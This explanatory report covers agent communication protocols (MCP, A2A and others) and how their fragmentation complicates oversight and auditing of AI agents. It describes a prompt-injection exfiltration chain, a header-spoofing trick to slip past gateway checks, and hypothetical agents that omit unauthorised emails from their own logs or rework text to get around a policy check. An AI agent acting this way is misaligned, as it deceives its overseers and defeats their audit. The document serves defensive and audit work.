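# How Fragmentation Among Agent Communication Protocols Affects Oversight and Auditability

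## What are agent protocols, and what does an auditor need from them?

An agent protocol is a published set of rules for the messages that an AI agent exchanges with other software. According to IBM's *What are AI agent protocols?*, the rules cover the syntax, structure and sequence of the messages, the role each side takes, and when and how it responds. A protocol lets programs from different makers communicate, but it does not coordinate their work; other software assigns tasks to the agents.

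The two best-known protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025. Agents use MCP to call tools and read data, and A2A to find other agents and hand them tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a body within the Linux Foundation, hosts both. A single task can use both protocols and pass through several companies' systems, and each part of the task has its own messages and identifiers. Anyone who supervises agents, or investigates them after an accident, has to combine these parts into one account.

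### Agents, tool calls and hosts

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools or other agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents by their capacity to make decisions and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". An agent takes in instructions, fetches further information based on them, may act, and returns a response. It may repeat these steps many times before it finishes.

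The language model inside an agent only produces output; it cannot open a database or place an order by itself. To do such things, it writes a tool call containing the name of a tool and the arguments to run it with. The host, which is the application that runs the model, sends the call to the program that offers the tool, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls a server, and then adds the result to the model's conversation. The sample call in MCP's documentation is a weather query with an identifying number, a method (`tools/call`), a tool name (`weather_current`) and two arguments, San Francisco and imperial units.

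In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the specification's 2026-07-28 version, the host enforces consent and security rules and keeps the full conversation. Each server receives only the information it needs and cannot see into the other servers. This protects privacy, but it also means that a server's log covers only that server's calls, so an investigator who cannot obtain the host's records has only a partial record of what happened.

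A2A draws a stricter boundary. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the protocol treats the agent at the other end as opaque, so the client does not get that agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The client gets an Agent Card (a document in which the operator lists the agent's abilities, address and accepted credentials), a task identifier, and the states the task passes through.

### Specification, SDK and deployment

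In everyday use, "protocol" can mean a specification, an SDK or a deployment. The specification is the written rules, in which "must" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The SDK is the software library developers use to implement those rules, usually without writing messages by hand. A deployment is one organisation's running installation, with its own SDK version, connected servers and logs.

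Each level can fail separately. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, turned the texts of five protocols into formal models, searched the models for unsafe sequences of events, and replayed many of those sequences against real SDKs. The MCP specification they used (version 2025-11-25) requires servers to sanitise tool output so that hidden instructions in it do not steer the model. The SDK they tested (version 1.26.0) did no sanitising, and five malicious test inputs passed through unchanged.

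In their example of a deployment failure, a host connects to one server that fetches web pages and another that reads files. A hidden instruction on a web page enters the model's conversation, and the agent reads a private file through the second server and sends the contents out through the first. Each call is well formed and looks valid on its own, and the harm appears only in the combined sequence. A sentence in a specification is therefore weak evidence of what a particular installation did. The evidence is even weaker for logging, because Zheng and colleagues classed the logging of security events in MCP as a recommendation.

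### The supplies order

In a hypothetical case, an employee asks an office agent to reorder laboratory supplies. The agent reads the stock database through MCP and sends the order through A2A to a supplier's agent, which fills it using its own tools. The supplier delivers 900 units instead of 90, and someone must find out why. The employee may have typed an extra zero, the stock figure may have been wrong, or the office agent may have misread it. Or perhaps the message to the supplier said 90, and the supplier's agent took that to mean 90 boxes of ten.

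Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) describe a similar case in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. A user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket they cannot cancel. Without records that link the request, the delegation and the booking, the user cannot tell which of the three agents was at fault and has no basis for demanding a refund. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft itself is not a standard.

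### Oversight and audit

Oversight means seeing an action as it happens and being able to stop it, while audit means reconstructing the action afterwards. A purchasing manager who sees "900" on an approval screen and cancels the order is exercising oversight, whereas someone who opens the logs after the delivery is doing an audit. Kühlewind and Birkholz limit their architecture to audit and leave enforcement during the task out of scope.

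Oversight requires a person or system that can intervene in an action, with enough information to judge it and enough time to respond. Auditing can happen later, but it requires records that outlast the task and that an outsider can connect and trust. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call this property auditability and distinguish it from accountability, the ability to judge whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility if it did not. They argue that no agent system can have accountability without auditability.

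One piece of software can serve both purposes. Aegis, a program tested by Nian and colleagues, intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. It also keeps a signed record of each decision. In the tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to respond. The 48 attacks are too few to show how Aegis would perform against a determined opponent, but the delay was short enough to counter the objection that such control points are too slow to use.

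Aegis's records were weakest on responsibility. They identified the program that made a call and its session, but not the full chain of delegation behind it. In the supplies order, the buyer could place a control like Aegis in front of the outgoing purchase, but it could not monitor the tools that the supplier's agent used next.

Nian and colleagues point out that an auditor can gather surviving evidence after the event, but cannot add a missing field or strengthen the protection of an old log. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what to keep, and it is unclear who should do so across company boundaries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across agents and organisations. That works well inside one firm, but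 in the supplies order the buyer and the supplier each coordinate their own agents, and neither runs a layer that spans both.

### What the auditor has to establish

Nian and colleagues reduce an audit to five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, Internet-Draft, July 2026) would require every audit event to record the agent, the person or system it acted for, the resource, the action requested, the decision on that action, the time, and an identifier for matching related events. Two further fields cover any risk assessment behind the decision and any later withdrawal of access. Together, these two lists give an auditor six things to find out about a task that crosses from one protocol to another.

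| Question | In the supplies order | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The office agent, the supplier's agent, or another agent behind it | A verified agent identifier on each action |
| For whom? | The employee, the laboratory or the supplier | The identity of whoever delegated the task |
| With what permission? | Whether anyone approved 900 units, or only "an order" | A grant that covers the quantity |
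| On what input? | The stock figure the agent read and the number it sent | The arguments and results of each call |
| In what order? | Whether the approval came before or after the number changed | Times, and a link from each step to the one that prompted it |
| Can the records be trusted? | Whether either company could have altered or omitted entries | A matching record from a party that does not control the agent |

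The fourth row is easy to overlook. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, examined the successor to the Kasselman draft, which the IETF's WIMSE working group adopted in September 2026, and found that its minimum fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A quantity is also such an argument, so a log could meet the draft's minimum and show that the office agent placed an authorised order at 10:02 without recording the quantity, 900.

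Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many events the log holds. Suppose the buyer requires a manager's approval for any order above 500 units. If the log doesn't include quantities, the auditor can report neither compliance nor violation, only that the question is undecidable.

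A click is poor evidence of permission. Zhao describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. For one message, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation under an employee's account, and the mail gateway logged the delivery. But the authorisation server, the system that issues permissions, had a complete log for the period and no grant that covered the message. The firm's policy requires such a grant, so that one email refutes its claim. Kasselman and colleagues likewise write that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and that a developer must bind them to a grant that others can verify. Even a proper grant does not show what the approver understood. If the screen in the supplies order read "Place order?", the employee may have agreed without seeing the number.

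The order of events can change what an action means, even when the log describes the action correctly. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, rewrites the text and gets human approval on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the agent passed the check without trouble or tried to get around it. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose giving every record a shared trace identifier and a reference to the preceding event, so that an auditor can reconstruct the sequence from records held by different parties.

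An auditor also needs to be able to trust the log. Many systems offer tamper-evident logs, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain. This protects the entries in the log but doesn't reveal what the agent left out. Zhao gives the example of an agent that sends three emails, two with permission and one without, and omits the unpermitted one from its log. Its log is then identical to that of an agent that sent only the two permitted emails, so no method that reads only this log can reliably determine whether every email had permission, even if the log is signed. An auditor could distinguish the two cases with a record from a mail gateway that every message must pass through. Zhao also cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and false entries. A fingerprint chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them,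 while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

A violation is therefore easier to prove than compliance. An auditor can refute a claim of compliance with one unauthorised action and a complete record of permissions, but confirming the claim requires evidence that nothing went unrecorded. In the supplies order, if someone can match the supplier's record of the incoming purchase to the buyer's log, it helps by providing a second, independent record of what the office agent sent.

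It is still unclear how far deployed systems can meet these demands. Booth and colleagues asked industry how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to tie each action back to a human authorisation. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since published a summary of the replies and still invites comments on its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

### Four kinds of fragmentation

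"Fragmentation" covers four situations, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

Some agent protocols compete to do the same job. IBM launched its Agent Communication Protocol for exchanges between agents, which A2A also handles, and the project merged into A2A in August 2025, as Ghumare recounts. Other protocols for communication between agents remain, including the Agent Network Protocol and Agora. An auditor has to read several formats for the same kind of event until the competing protocols merge or one clearly wins. The names can also cause confusion, since ACP has stood for the Agent Communication Protocol, the Agent Client Protocol (for coding agents) and the Agentic Commerce Protocol.

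MCP and A2A, by contrast, divide the work between them. Ghumare expects a typical A2A agent to call MCP servers, so one task needs both. A bridge is software that carries content or authority from one protocol connection to another. Zheng and colleagues found that none of the protocols they studied assigns responsibility for securing bridges. The supplies order involves this kind of fragmentation because the purchase has to cross from MCP to A2A, even if both companies run the newest versions and implement them perfectly.

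Versions of a single protocol can also be incompatible. An A2A client built for version 0.3 gets an error from an agent that offers only version 1.0, so the agent's operator has to advertise both versions to let older clients connect. MCP has undergone deeper changes. Version 2026-07-28 removed several features of its predecessor, 2025-11-25, including the opening handshake, protocol-level sessions and the header that carried the session identifier, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). An investigator who used that identifier to group an agent's calls will need another method under the new version. Before this release, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP had no formal policy for removing features, and breaking changes could arrive without warning. The new policy requires at least twelve months between deprecation and removal.

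Two products can follow the same version of the same protocol and behave differently because their developers implemented different parts of it. Zheng and colleagues traced who was responsible for each security control in four protocols and found 32 gaps. In 18 of them, the specification made someone responsible for the control, but the SDK provided no way to implement it. Each developer then has to build the control or do without it, and an auditor cannot tell from the version number which they did.

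## Which protocols do agents use, and how incompatible are they?

Suppose the office agent in the supplies order is restocking gloves. It looks up the stock with one MCP call and sends the supplier's agent one A2A task. The sample messages below use invented names and numbers but follow the current protocol versions, MCP 2026-07-28 and A2A 1.0.

### A tool call in MCP

The host contains an MCP client, a component that exchanges messages with one server. To look up the stock, the client sends a single web request:

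```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: stock.lab.example
Mcp-Name: get_stock
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "get_stock",
   "arguments": {"item": "gloves"},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
        {"name": "office-agent", "version": "1.0"},
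     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
```

The request headers repeat the method and the tool's name, so a gateway can route or refuse the call without reading the body. If the headers and body don't match, the server rejects the request, according to the release candidate notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The request body is JSON, a text format made of labelled fields. `arguments` holds the tool's input, and `_meta` holds the protocol version, the client's name and the optional features the client supports. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the specification requires requests to include the version and the supported features but only recommends including the name, so a valid request need not identify the program that sent it.

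The server replies:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "complete",
   "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Gloves in stock: 10"}],
   "isError": false}}
```

The matching `id` tells the client which request the reply belongs to. If the server first needs something from the user, such as a confirmation, it returns the result type `input_required` with its questions. The client then repeats the original call with the answers attached. Earlier versions of the protocol needed an open connection for this (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

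Each tool also has a schema, a formal description of the arguments it accepts. The schema of a tool for placing orders could require the quantity to be a whole number.

### A task in A2A

Before the office agent can order anything, it needs the supplier's Agent Card, which A2A clients look for at a fixed path on the supplier's website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. A shortened card looks like this:

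```
{"name": "Supplier order agent",
 "supportedInterfaces": [
   {"url": "https://supplier.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"}],
 "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": false},
 "skills": [{"id": "orders", "name": "Take orders"}]}
```

`supportedInterfaces` lists the ways to reach the agent, in order of preference. A2A has three bindings, which are different encodings of the same operations: JSON-RPC (the format MCP also uses), gRPC (a compact binary format) and plain HTTP with JSON. The client uses the first entry it supports. If it supports none, the two agents cannot communicate, even if both use A2A 1.0.

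Suppose the office agent asks for the right number of gloves:

```
POST /a2a/message:send HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
A2A-Version: 1.0

{"message": {"role": "ROLE_USER", "messageId": "msg-41",
   "parts": [{"text": "Please send 90 gloves."}]}}
```

The supplier's agent opens a task and gives it an identifier. Ghumare lists nine states for a task. Two mean that the work is under way (submitted and working), and two mean that it has paused because the agent needs more input or authorisation. Four are final: completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. The ninth is a technical placeholder. By default the client's call waits until the task pauses or ends, but for longer jobs the client can ask for the state at intervals, keep a stream open, or register a web address to which the supplier's agent sends updates. The last update might be:

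```
{"statusUpdate": {"taskId": "task-318", "contextId": "ctx-12",
   "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"}}}
```

The supplier's agent sends the task's output, such as an order confirmation, separately as what A2A calls an artifact. For a simple request, the agent may reply with a plain message instead of creating a task, so there is no task identifier or sequence of states.

A2A specifies the format of a message but leaves the two agents to interpret its content. If the office agent asks for "90 gloves" in free text, the supplier's agent can take that to mean 90 boxes and still report the task as completed. The office agent could instead send structured data with a quantity field, but the two companies would have to agree on what the field means. An MCP tool at least declares its arguments in advance.

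### The other protocols, and three meanings of "ACP"

Three protocols share the abbreviation ACP, but only IBM's Agent Communication Protocol did the same job as A2A. As Branscombe explains in *The protocol proliferation problem* (2026), the Agent Client Protocol connects coding agents to code editors, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets agents buy from merchants. A log entry labelled only "ACP" could therefore refer to a conversation between agents, a change to a program or a purchase.

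The Agent Network Protocol does much the same job as A2A. It gives each agent a decentralised identifier, which is a name whose owner can prove control of it without a central registry. It also lets two agents negotiate the format of their exchange. AGNTCY, a Linux Foundation project that began at Cisco, covers how agents find and identify each other.

Most of these protocols run over HTTP, the protocol of the web, although MCP can also connect programs on the same computer directly. In *Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)*, a single-author Internet-Draft, Hood (2026) objects that agent traffic over HTTP looks the same as requests from people, and proposes a separate transport protocol for agents. But HTTP helps oversight because an organisation can send MCP and A2A traffic through the same kind of gateway.

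Different payment protocols cover different stages of a purchase. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) and the Agentic Commerce Protocol structure the exchange with the merchant. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Verifiable Intent let an agent prove what the user approved. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *how does agentic commerce work*, no one has published an open standard for the payment credential that works across payment networks. Two other protocols, MPP and x402, handle payments by machines, such as an agent paying for access to a data service. Stripe's *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce* presents them as companions to MCP and UCP. If the office agent also paid for the gloves, the task could involve four or five protocols instead of two.

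### From rivals to neighbours

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Google released A2A in April 2025. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation that June, with Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as founding organisations. According to *MCP vs A2A in 2026* (2026), IBM's protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, and IBM's engineers joined the technical steering committee. A2A's maintainers froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, and on 17 August the project moved into the AAIF, which already hosted MCP.

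IBM's merger in August 2025 removed a protocol, so developers had one fewer format to support. The August 2026 move into the AAIF put A2A and MCP under one foundation, but each kept its own specification, SDKs and version numbers. The foundation's *Projects* page lists them as two of ten separate projects. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) still describes MCP as the "vertical" link from an agent to its tools and A2A as the "horizontal" link between agents.

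### How widely agents use them

Partner lists are a poor guide to how widely a protocol is used, because a company can join one without running any agents. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* put the number of organisations supporting A2A at more than 150 in July 2025. A2A Protocol gave the same figure in August 2026, even though A2A had absorbed a rival and reached version 1.0 in the intervening year.

MCP is downloaded far more than A2A. veda.ng (2026) counted 328 million downloads of MCP's Python SDK in the 30 days to 9 August 2026, about 23 times the 14 million for A2A's. MCP's JavaScript SDK had another 198 million. The MCP total is consistent with the project's own figure of close to half a billion downloads a month across its main SDKs.

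These download counts overstate deliberate use, especially for MCP. Automated builds download the same package repeatedly, and several popular agent toolkits install MCP's SDK whether or not the developer wants it. The real gap could be much smaller than 23 to 1, though only an extreme distortion would reverse it.

The same audit checked 28 large consumer and business websites for Agent Cards and found none. Between 12 and 14 of the sites published `llms.txt`, a plain text file that describes a site to language models, so some large companies will add a file for machines when it takes little effort. An Agent Card takes more effort because it has to point to a working agent that strangers can call. The audit could not detect agents that companies run on private networks or share only with partners, and A2A Protocol reports production use in supply chains and financial services. A2A may well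 be common inside companies and between partners, but there is little sign of the open web of agents that its discovery system was built for.

*Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compares a broader set of measures: GitHub stars (bookmarks on the site where developers share code), package downloads and recent code changes, as of 19 November 2026. Edwards found that the most heavily announced protocols were often not the most used. MCP had largely become the standard for tool access and A2A for communication between agents, but no method for proving an agent's identity and authority was clearly ahead.

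Edwards runs two companies, Authrty and cheqd, and cheqd sells verified identities and signed credentials for agents, so an unsettled identity market suits that business. Edwards also reports, against that interest, that the most downloaded identity project was Web Bot Auth, which is led by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and does not use the kind of credential cheqd sells. Edwards adds that Web Bot Auth is narrower in scope, because it identifies which agent sent a request but not whom the agent acts for. Trent (2026) had drawn the same contrast between protocols and identity in September, in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*.

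Some agents bypass these protocols. Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, recalls that interest in MCP faded in late 2025, once developers saw that an agent with a command line could do most of what MCP offered. Such an agent can write its own web requests, and no agent protocol governs their form. Willison has since returned to MCP, partly because its tools are easier to audit and control.

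### Same name, different messages

Two programs can both use A2A, or both use MCP, and still fail to understand each other. Both protocols changed their message formats in 2026:

| | Older version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| **A2A** | **0.3** | **1.0** |
| Sending a message | `message/send` | `SendMessage` |
| A task in progress | `working` | `TASK_STATE_WORKING` |
| A piece of text | An object labelled `"kind": "text"` | A field named `text` |
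| The agent's address | One `url` | An ordered list, `supportedInterfaces` |
| **MCP** | **2025-11-25** | **2026-07-28** |
| First contact | An `initialize` exchange | None needed |
| State kept between calls | Optional session | Identifiers passed as ordinary arguments |
| Error for a missing resource | -32002 | -32602 |

Software that searches A2A logs for `working` will find nothing in the records of a 1.0 agent. Version 1.0 also raises an error when an agent sends a quick message and then task updates in the same reply, which 0.3 servers tolerated. Developers discover this error only when the agent runs.

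Versions 0.3 and 1.0 of A2A will coexist for some time. Ghumare notes that the JavaScript SDK did not fully support 1.0 until July 2026, four months after the specification froze, and that the project's six SDKs are not updated on the same schedule. Vectara's *A2A Protocol* documentation, from a company that sells AI search and agents, describes separate addresses for 0.3 and 1.0. Its Agent Card for 1.0 is at `/.well-known/a2a/v1/agent-card.json`, so a client that checks only the standard path may miss it.

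MCP's change was more fundamental. It removed the opening handshake and sessions, so each request has to stand alone. If the protocol versions do not match, the server returns an error. Developers who had used the experimental system for long-running tasks in version 2025-11-25 had to rewrite that part of their software.

One of MCP's smaller changes could easily mislead an investigator. If a client's connection broke while it waited for a reply, the older version let it resume the message stream. The new version requires it to send the request again with a new number. The records can therefore show two requests for one intended action, and the server may have carried out the first before the connection broke.

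Messages without a version label can also mislead investigators, because neither protocol treats them as current. A2A treats a request with no version header as version 0.3. The Python SDK documented in Model Context Protocol's *mcp types* falls back to a version from March 2025. An investigator who finds an unlabelled message should start by interpreting it under the older rules.

### MCP moves onto A2A's ground

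At first, the two protocols were easy to tell apart, because only A2A was built for work that might take hours. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The New MCP Roadmap*, both lead maintainers of MCP, argue that simple requests and replies no longer suit agents that work for long periods and need steering along the way. The features they plan, together with some that MCP already has, cover much of what A2A does:

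| Job | A2A 1.0 | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a service before contact | Agent Card | Server Card, which a working group is designing |
| Hand over a long job | Task | Tasks extension, which the maintainers plan to move into the specification |
| Ask how the job is going | `GetTask` | `tasks/get` |
| Send news to a waiting client | Streams and webhooks | Progress messages now, webhooks and channels planned |
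| List existing jobs | `ListTasks`, new in 1.0 | None, since the 2026-07-28 redesign dropped `tasks/list` |
| Transfer files | Message parts with the file or a link to it | Extension at an early stage |

A webhook is a web address that a client registers to receive updates from a server. Without webhooks, an MCP client has to keep checking whether a long job has finished. The MCP roadmap also includes a standard way for servers to recognise agents that act for an absent user or pass narrower authority to sub-agents.

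The file extension adds to the overlap. *Exploring File Uploads and Downloads in MCP* (Delimarsky and St. Charles, 2026) describes a design in which the client sends the server a file's details, receives a ticket, and then moves the file directly to or from storage, bypassing the MCP server.

With these features, the supplier could offer its ordering service either as an A2A agent that accepts requests in ordinary language or as an MCP server with a `place_order` tool that returns a task identifier while the order is processed. The same AI agent could handle the orders in either case. A2A would keep some advantages, such as letting the client have an open-ended conversation with an agent without seeing its tools. But these may not justify a second protocol for a routine order, and developers have a reason to try MCP first because it is more widely deployed.

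The roadmap's five priorities do not include a merger with A2A. A supplier with many customers may therefore end up offering both versions of the service, with two sets of messages for the same kind of order.

### Which kinds of fragmentation are shrinking?

Protocols now compete less over carrying messages and more over discovery, the step in which an agent finds a service it does not yet know. In April 2026, Agent Community judged in *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* (2026) that no single protocol had become the standard for discovery. Agent Community maintains a candidate of its own, but its view gained support in June, when a coalition including Google, Microsoft and GitHub published another draft, Agentic Resource Discovery (Southern, *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec*, 2026). Branscombe suggests that companies want their own discovery protocols because whoever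 controls how agents find services can influence which services they find.

The need to combine protocols within one task is not shrinking. The AAIF still presents MCP and A2A as parts of one stack, and purchases also use payment protocols. The changes planned in MCP's roadmap could let some tasks run on MCP alone, but only if both companies choose it for the whole exchange.

Incompatibility between versions grew sharply in 2026, but it is also the kind most likely to shrink with time. MCP's maintainers describe the July release as a necessary clean break and expect developers to adopt later versions without rewriting how their software connects. That should reduce new incompatibilities, but it won't help with installations that never upgrade. Investigators will also need to read old records long after the software that produced them is gone.

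Differences between products that follow the same version will probably increase, because both protocols leave more choices to developers. MCP's extensions have their own version numbers, so "MCP 2026-07-28" does not show whether a server supports Tasks, or which version of it. In A2A, streaming and webhooks are optional, and developers choose which bindings each agent supports. MCP's maintainers have begun to limit these differences by requiring a matching test before a change to the standard becomes final, and by scoring the official SDKs against those tests. The scores do not cover the servers that companies build with the SDKs, where developers can still switch off or replace features.

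## What do the protocols record about an agent's actions?

MCP and A2A define the messages that programs exchange, but the companies running those programs decide which messages to store and for how long. An investigator can therefore find only information that the messages contained and the companies kept. MCP's 2026-07-28 version changed what the messages contain. It removed the identifier that used to link an agent's calls, began phasing out the protocol's own logging feature, and added fields that gateways and monitoring software can read.

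### Linking calls without a session

Under version 2025-11-25, a server could issue a session identifier when a client first connected, and the client then sent it with every later request. If the office agent looked up gloves, masks and pipettes in one session, the stock server could log the same identifier with each call, so an investigator could find all three with one search.

In practice the identifier was less dependable. Servers did not have to issue one, as Vaswani notes in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), and what a session covered varied by client. In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal that removed sessions, Alexander (2026) reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call. Most desktop programs opened one at launch and kept it until they closed, and web clients typically opened one per page load. One identifier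 could therefore cover a single call or several unrelated conversations.

Some operators relied on the session identifier anyway. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, first ran its MCP servers without sessions. Its engineers could not track which clients were making which calls, so they started using session identifiers for analytics, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Stateless*. Alexander surveyed 1,000 open-source MCP servers and found that 90% made no use of the session identifier in their own code. But the survey had no category for logging, so it does not show how many operators used the identifier to group their records.

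Alexander advises these operators to group records by the authenticated user or by an identifier attached to each request. Grouping by user is crude because it combines everything the employee's agents did that day. A third option is a handle, an identifier that the server creates for one piece of work. A server might return a `basket_id` when the agent starts an order, and the model then passes it as an argument in each later call. The handle appears in both the host's conversation and the server's messages, so an investigator can match the two. But it links only the calls about that basket, so it would not connect the order to the stock lookup that prompted it.

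The number on each request also identifies it less reliably than before. The older version barred a client from reusing a number within a session. The new version only bars a client from reusing a number while its earlier request with that number is awaiting a reply, so a client can send many requests numbered 7 in a day.

When a user confirms an order, the client repeats the original call under a new number, so one approved order appears in the log as two calls. An investigator who counts calls without linking them could conclude that the agent ordered twice. To link them, the server can put its own identifier in a field called `requestState`, which the client sends back with the user's answer. The new version also helps by allowing a server to question the user only while it is processing a request from the client, so every question belongs to a call that the client made.

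### What a gateway can record

Since July, a gateway can log the name of every tool that an agent calls over HTTP, because a header now repeats the name given in the request body. To keep the log accurate, Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires servers that read the body to reject any request whose header and body don't match, with error -32020. Otherwise, an attacker could put `get_stock` in the header to pass the gateway's checks and `place_order` in the body for the server to run.

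The gateway receives the request before the server checks it, so its log also needs to include the server's reply. Otherwise, a rejected order will look the same as an accepted one. Older protocol versions have no such check, so the specification recommends that gateways enforcing rules based on these headers refuse requests with an old or missing version label. In June 2026, before the final release, the security company Akamai warned that mismatches could still get past security controls (SC Media, *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers*, 2026). The rule prevents this only where developers have implemented it, and Zheng and colleagues' tests of an earlier SDK give reason not to assume they have.

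The headers can also carry the argument that matters most in the supplies order. A server's developer can mark a tool's parameter for copying into a header, and clients that use HTTP must then comply. If the supplier offered ordering as an MCP tool and marked its quantity, the request would include these headers:

```
Mcp-Param-Quantity: 900
Mcp-Name: place_order
Mcp-Method: tools/call
```

The buyer's gateway could then record the 900, or hold the order for a manager. But the supplier, whose server defines the tool, chooses which parameters are copied into headers. Only text, whole numbers and true-or-false values can be copied, so a price with decimals would have to be sent as text. Akamai also warned that copying sensitive data into headers exposes it, which gives developers a reason to mark few parameters for copying. When an MCP server runs on the same computer as the host and communicates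 with it directly, there are no HTTP headers for a gateway to read.

### How a trace joins the records

MCP's maintainers now direct developers to OpenTelemetry for monitoring data. Many kinds of software already use this open standard, which follows a request mainly through a trace, a set of timed records that share an identifier. Proposal SEP-414, which became part of the July version, standardizes the field names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` for passing trace data along with an MCP message.

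Several SDKs already used these names. According to Model Context Protocol, the proposal was meant to stop other SDKs from choosing their own. If one program sent `traceparent` and the next looked for `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, the trace would break between them.

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) gives this example of a `traceparent` value:

```
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
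```

The format comes from Trace Context, a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), and has four parts:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `00` | The version of the format |
| `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | The trace identifier, which stays the same at every step |
| `00f067aa0ba902b7` | The identifier of the step that sent this request |
| `01` | A flag that the sender may have recorded this step (`00` means it did not) |

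OpenTelemetry calls the record of one step a span. Suppose the office agent's host sends this value with its stock query. The stock server keeps the trace identifier, creates a new identifier for its own step, and stores the host's step as the parent. When it queries the database, it passes on the same trace identifier with its own step as the parent. The three systems then hold these records, with the identifiers shortened:

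| Record held by | Step | Trace | This step | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Ask for the stock of gloves | `0af7…` | `00f0…` | None |
| Stock server | Run `get_stock` | `0af7…` | `53ce…` | `00f0…` |
| Database | Read the glove entry | `0af7…` | `a1d4…` | `53ce…` |

An investigator can collect every record marked `0af7…` and follow the parent links back from the database to the host. This works even if the three systems' clocks disagree, because the links do not depend on time. Two steps with the same parent are harder to put in order. If the host asked for approval in one step and sent the order in another, only their recorded times show which came first, and a clock that is a few seconds wrong could make them appear in reverse.

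The other two fields are supplementary. `tracestate` holds data for particular monitoring products, and `baggage` holds labels that programs pass from step to step, such as a purchase number.

### What A2A adds

A2A has its own identifiers. The office agent's message to the supplier was `msg-41`, and the supplier's agent replied with a task identifier, `task-318`, and a context identifier, `ctx-12`. The context groups related messages and tasks, so if the employee asked for more gloves the next day in the same conversation, the supplier's agent could open a new task under `ctx-12`.

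Both companies handle messages that contain the task identifier, so both can keep it, and it is the easiest way to match their records. MCP's core protocol has no equivalent identifier, although a server can provide one through a handle or the Tasks extension.

These identifiers cover only the exchange between the two agents. Neither protocol requires a field that connects the stock query, number 7, to message `msg-41`. The host could connect them by sending the same trace identifier inside its MCP message and in the `traceparent` header of its A2A request. A2A runs over HTTP, and the W3C standard lets any HTTP request carry that header.

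A2A also has an official Traceability extension. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) describe it as adding correlation identifiers, which link records of the same request in different systems. They found no tamper-evident log in it and no rules for replaying what happened. Because it is an extension, a supplier can run a fully valid A2A agent without it.

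Even if the supplier's agent continues the trace, the buyer may learn little about its work, because A2A treats that agent as opaque. The buyer's records might show that `task-318` took four minutes and completed. The supplier's records would include the step in which its agent turned 90 gloves into 90 boxes, but A2A gives the buyer no right to see those records. A shared trace identifier at least lets the buyer ask for specific records instead of everything from that afternoon.

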